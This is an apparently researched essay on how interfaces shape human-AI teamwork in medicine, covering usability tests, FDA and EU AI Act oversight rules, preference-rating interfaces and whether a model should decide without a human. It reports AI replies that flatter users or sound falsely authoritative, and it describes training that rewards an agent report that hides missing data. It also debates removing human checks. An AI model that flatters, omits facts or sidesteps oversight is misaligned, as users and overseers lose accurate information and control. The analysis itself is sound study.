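A usability test with 15 people is enough to find common mistakes but not to measure how often they happen. If one user in ten would misread a display, the chance that at least one of 15 will is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If one user in a hundred would misread it, the chance is only 14%. Comparing *f* between two displays requires hundreds of decisions.

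UCSF's overdose alert shows how the method would apply to software. The critical task is to notice a dangerous dose before the patient receives it. The tester would give doctors an order with the wrong unit and watch how they responded to the warning. Most doctors would probably read the warning if it were the only pop-up of the session, so to reproduce the problem, the test would have to show the alert among dozens of useless ones. AI tools are harder to test because their advice varies. The test needs cases where the advice is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

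### What the law requires of interfaces

In the United States, the interface can affect whether the law treats software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and replaced it with the current version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

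The fourth criterion, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is the most relevant. The software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on those recommendations. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain, among other things, who the intended patients are, what inputs the software needs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that it should give relevant facts about the individual patient and identify what is unknown. Another article there says the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. Urgency matters because a clinician with seconds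 to act can't review the basis for a recommendation.

This gives developers a reason to show evidence as well as a verdict. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they do in practice. A tool could put a full explanation behind an icon that hardly anyone clicks. The 2026 version also more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A single answer is easier to act on but can hide a plausible alternative, and only a test with clinicians would show which effect is larger for a given tool.

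Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper as rating risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach. If that description is accurate, neither criterion covers the risk that people will misread a correct output. The agency could still add it, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

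#### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses interfaces more directly. It distinguishes between *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, how to interpret its output (European Commission, *Article 13*).

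Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. For some biometric systems, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because people who have been listening to one another, like the crew of the Vincennes, can share the same mistake.

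Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed both in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for showing that people can interpret a system's output correctly.

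*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 ignores a basic problem: people trust accurate systems more, and those who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails. This is slightly unfair, because Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, as the US Army found when it changed its Patriot training after 2003. A stricter rule would require providers to measure *o*. Article 13 requires them to report the system's accuracy, which they can do without knowing how often users are right.

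### Alignment or product design

*Alignment* usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. By that definition, most of the failures described so far look like ordinary product design problems. The Aegis computer had no goals to correct, and training it would not have put the aircraft's altitude on the captain's screen. If every confusing menu counts as an alignment failure, the term stops being useful, and researchers may neglect the harder problem of systems that work against their users.

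A language model produces much of its own interface, since its training affects how confident it sounds, what it mentions first and what it leaves out. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of technically correct replies that could do harm. One agrees too readily with a user's account of a quarrel, one sounds so authoritative about an uncertain business decision that the user stops looking for other opinions, and one responds to distress in the wrong tone. Redesigning the menus would not fix any of these, though the paper offers no data on how often they happen.

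Interfaces also affect training. Developers improve models partly by showing people several responses on a screen and asking which they prefer. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes the interface OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the software turned each ranking into pairwise comparisons for training. Nine responses produce 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them, so misjudging one response can distort up to eight comparisons.

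Suppose two agents report on the sales files, and only one mentions that March is missing. A rater who can't see the agents' logs may prefer the report that leaves this out, and training would then reward the omission. A better interface could prevent this. Shi describes an experimental one called DxHF, which splits two responses into claims and draws lines between the matching ones. This should make it easier to notice a claim that appears in only one response. Shi gives no figures for how much this improves the feedback, and an interface that lists only claims would not reveal a fact that both responses left out.

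Others object that human-computer interaction already has the methods, so AI researchers should use them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those methods rely on surveys, trained observers and people thinking aloud, which would not work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote participants. That is true of leaderboards, but a hospital testing one alert doesn't need a leaderboard and could use the existing methods now.

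Who can fix a problem matters more than what it is called. Alignment researchers can help if retraining the model would have prevented the harm, but not if only a different screen would have. With a language model, either change would often have worked, so a company that keeps its alignment and design teams apart will probably fix such problems slowly.

### Developer or deployer

A developer can reasonably say that it can't test in every clinic. It does not know how many other alerts a nurse sees, how long appointments last or whether anyone has trained the staff. At Vanderbilt, the choice between a pop-up and an icon had nothing to do with the model. Penda rewrote its definition of a red alert and coached its clinicians, which OpenAI could not have done remotely.

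The deployer has an equally good argument that the developer should pay for the test. A small clinic can't recruit hundreds of participants, may not know which errors the model tends to make, and can't change how the model phrases its advice. The developer can see the same misunderstanding in thousands of conversations. It also profits from every sale, and if it doesn't run the test, all of its customers will have to run their own.

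Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for deployers to carry out, or do both. This division is sensible as long as someone checks that the two sides' measures work together. With Patriot, the designers relied on operators to catch errors, while the Army trained those operators to trust the computer.

A workable rule would require whoever controls a part of the interface to test it. The developer would publish *f* and *o* for a standard display, along with the outputs it used. A hospital that kept that display could then run a small check with its own staff, while one that changed it would have to repeat the comparison. This rule would not help much with a general chatbot, where the user is alone at home and the deployer is often the developer, who then bears the whole responsibility.

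### Whether tests can keep up

OpenAI had retired the version used in the trial by the time the Oxford results appeared. Companies can change a chatbot's wording overnight. People also change with practice, as the participants in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did. A sceptic could conclude that every interaction evaluation is out of date by the time it is published.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that not every version needs the full test. They propose three levels: quick benchmarks of the model alone, simulated or simplified teamwork while a design is still changing, and trials with real participants for systems close to release. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a way to connect the levels. Once an experiment has shown that a model behaviour affects people, developers can test for that behaviour automatically. For example, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made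 people trust an answer more without helping them judge it. A developer could measure the length of explanations in every new version and run another experiment only if they had become longer.

Simulated users are the weakest part of this plan, but they may improve. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations from ChatBench, and the correlation between its results and those of real users rose by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not seen. That is a large improvement, but the new questions covered the same subjects and involved the same kind of participant, so the simulator may not predict how a frightened patient describes chest pain. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that simulated users probably show too little tiredness, emotion and bias, and many interface failures depend on these.

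Companies could also test displays on their real users. The Vanderbilt trial did this, so it ran at the same speed as the clinic. An online service with millions of users could collect 356 decisions per group within minutes, although it would learn much more slowly which decisions were right. The difficulty is consent. The researchers in the Yale kidney trial did not ask for it because they expected minimal risk, but they later withdrew that assumption. Consent hardly matters for a change to the colour of a button, but a company that hides health warnings from half of its users should first get an ethics committee's approval.

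### Whether the model should decide alone

If a model is more accurate than the people who use it, the simplest way to eliminate the interface problem is to remove the people. The endoscopy system was right 85% of the time, while the doctors who used it were right 74%. This is not unusual. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and sums up the pattern as "failure in judgment, success in creation". If a better display can't close the gap, involving the doctor gives patients worse diagnoses.

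But accuracy alone can't settle the question. A person is worth including if the errors they catch do more harm than the errors they introduce:

(1 − a) × o × c > a × (1 − f)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, and *c* is the average harm of an error the person catches divided by the average harm of one they introduce. For the endoscopists, the left side is 0.15 × 0.36 × c, or 0.054c, and the right side is 0.85 × 0.19, or 0.16. They should stay if *c* is more than about three. The published totals aren't enough to calculate *c*, because either kind of error can be a missed cancer or a false alarm.

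There are other reasons to be cautious about removing the person. Researchers measure *a* on cases whose answers they know. The model may do worse on a new scanner or a different population, and a person may be the only one who notices. Poor results may also come from a poor display. In the X-ray experiment, removing the radiologists would have wasted information that they had and the AI lacked. Teams sometimes combine their knowledge well. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone.

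Supporters of automation can reply that a person who approves everything isn't a safeguard. If *o* is close to zero, the left side of the inequality is too, and their approval only makes the system look supervised. Adding such a person may even be harmful if the developer relaxes its own checks because "a human reviews every case".

The reply is correct about people who never catch errors, but an organisation can't know whether it employs such people until it has measured *o*. It should first test a better display, then compare the team with the model alone on recent cases that include rare and serious errors. If the model still does better after accounting for the harms, it is reasonable to let it decide those cases alone, provided the law allows it and someone keeps checking a random sample. The answer can also differ between cases within one job. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, calculated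 how to divide X-rays between radiologists and the AI.
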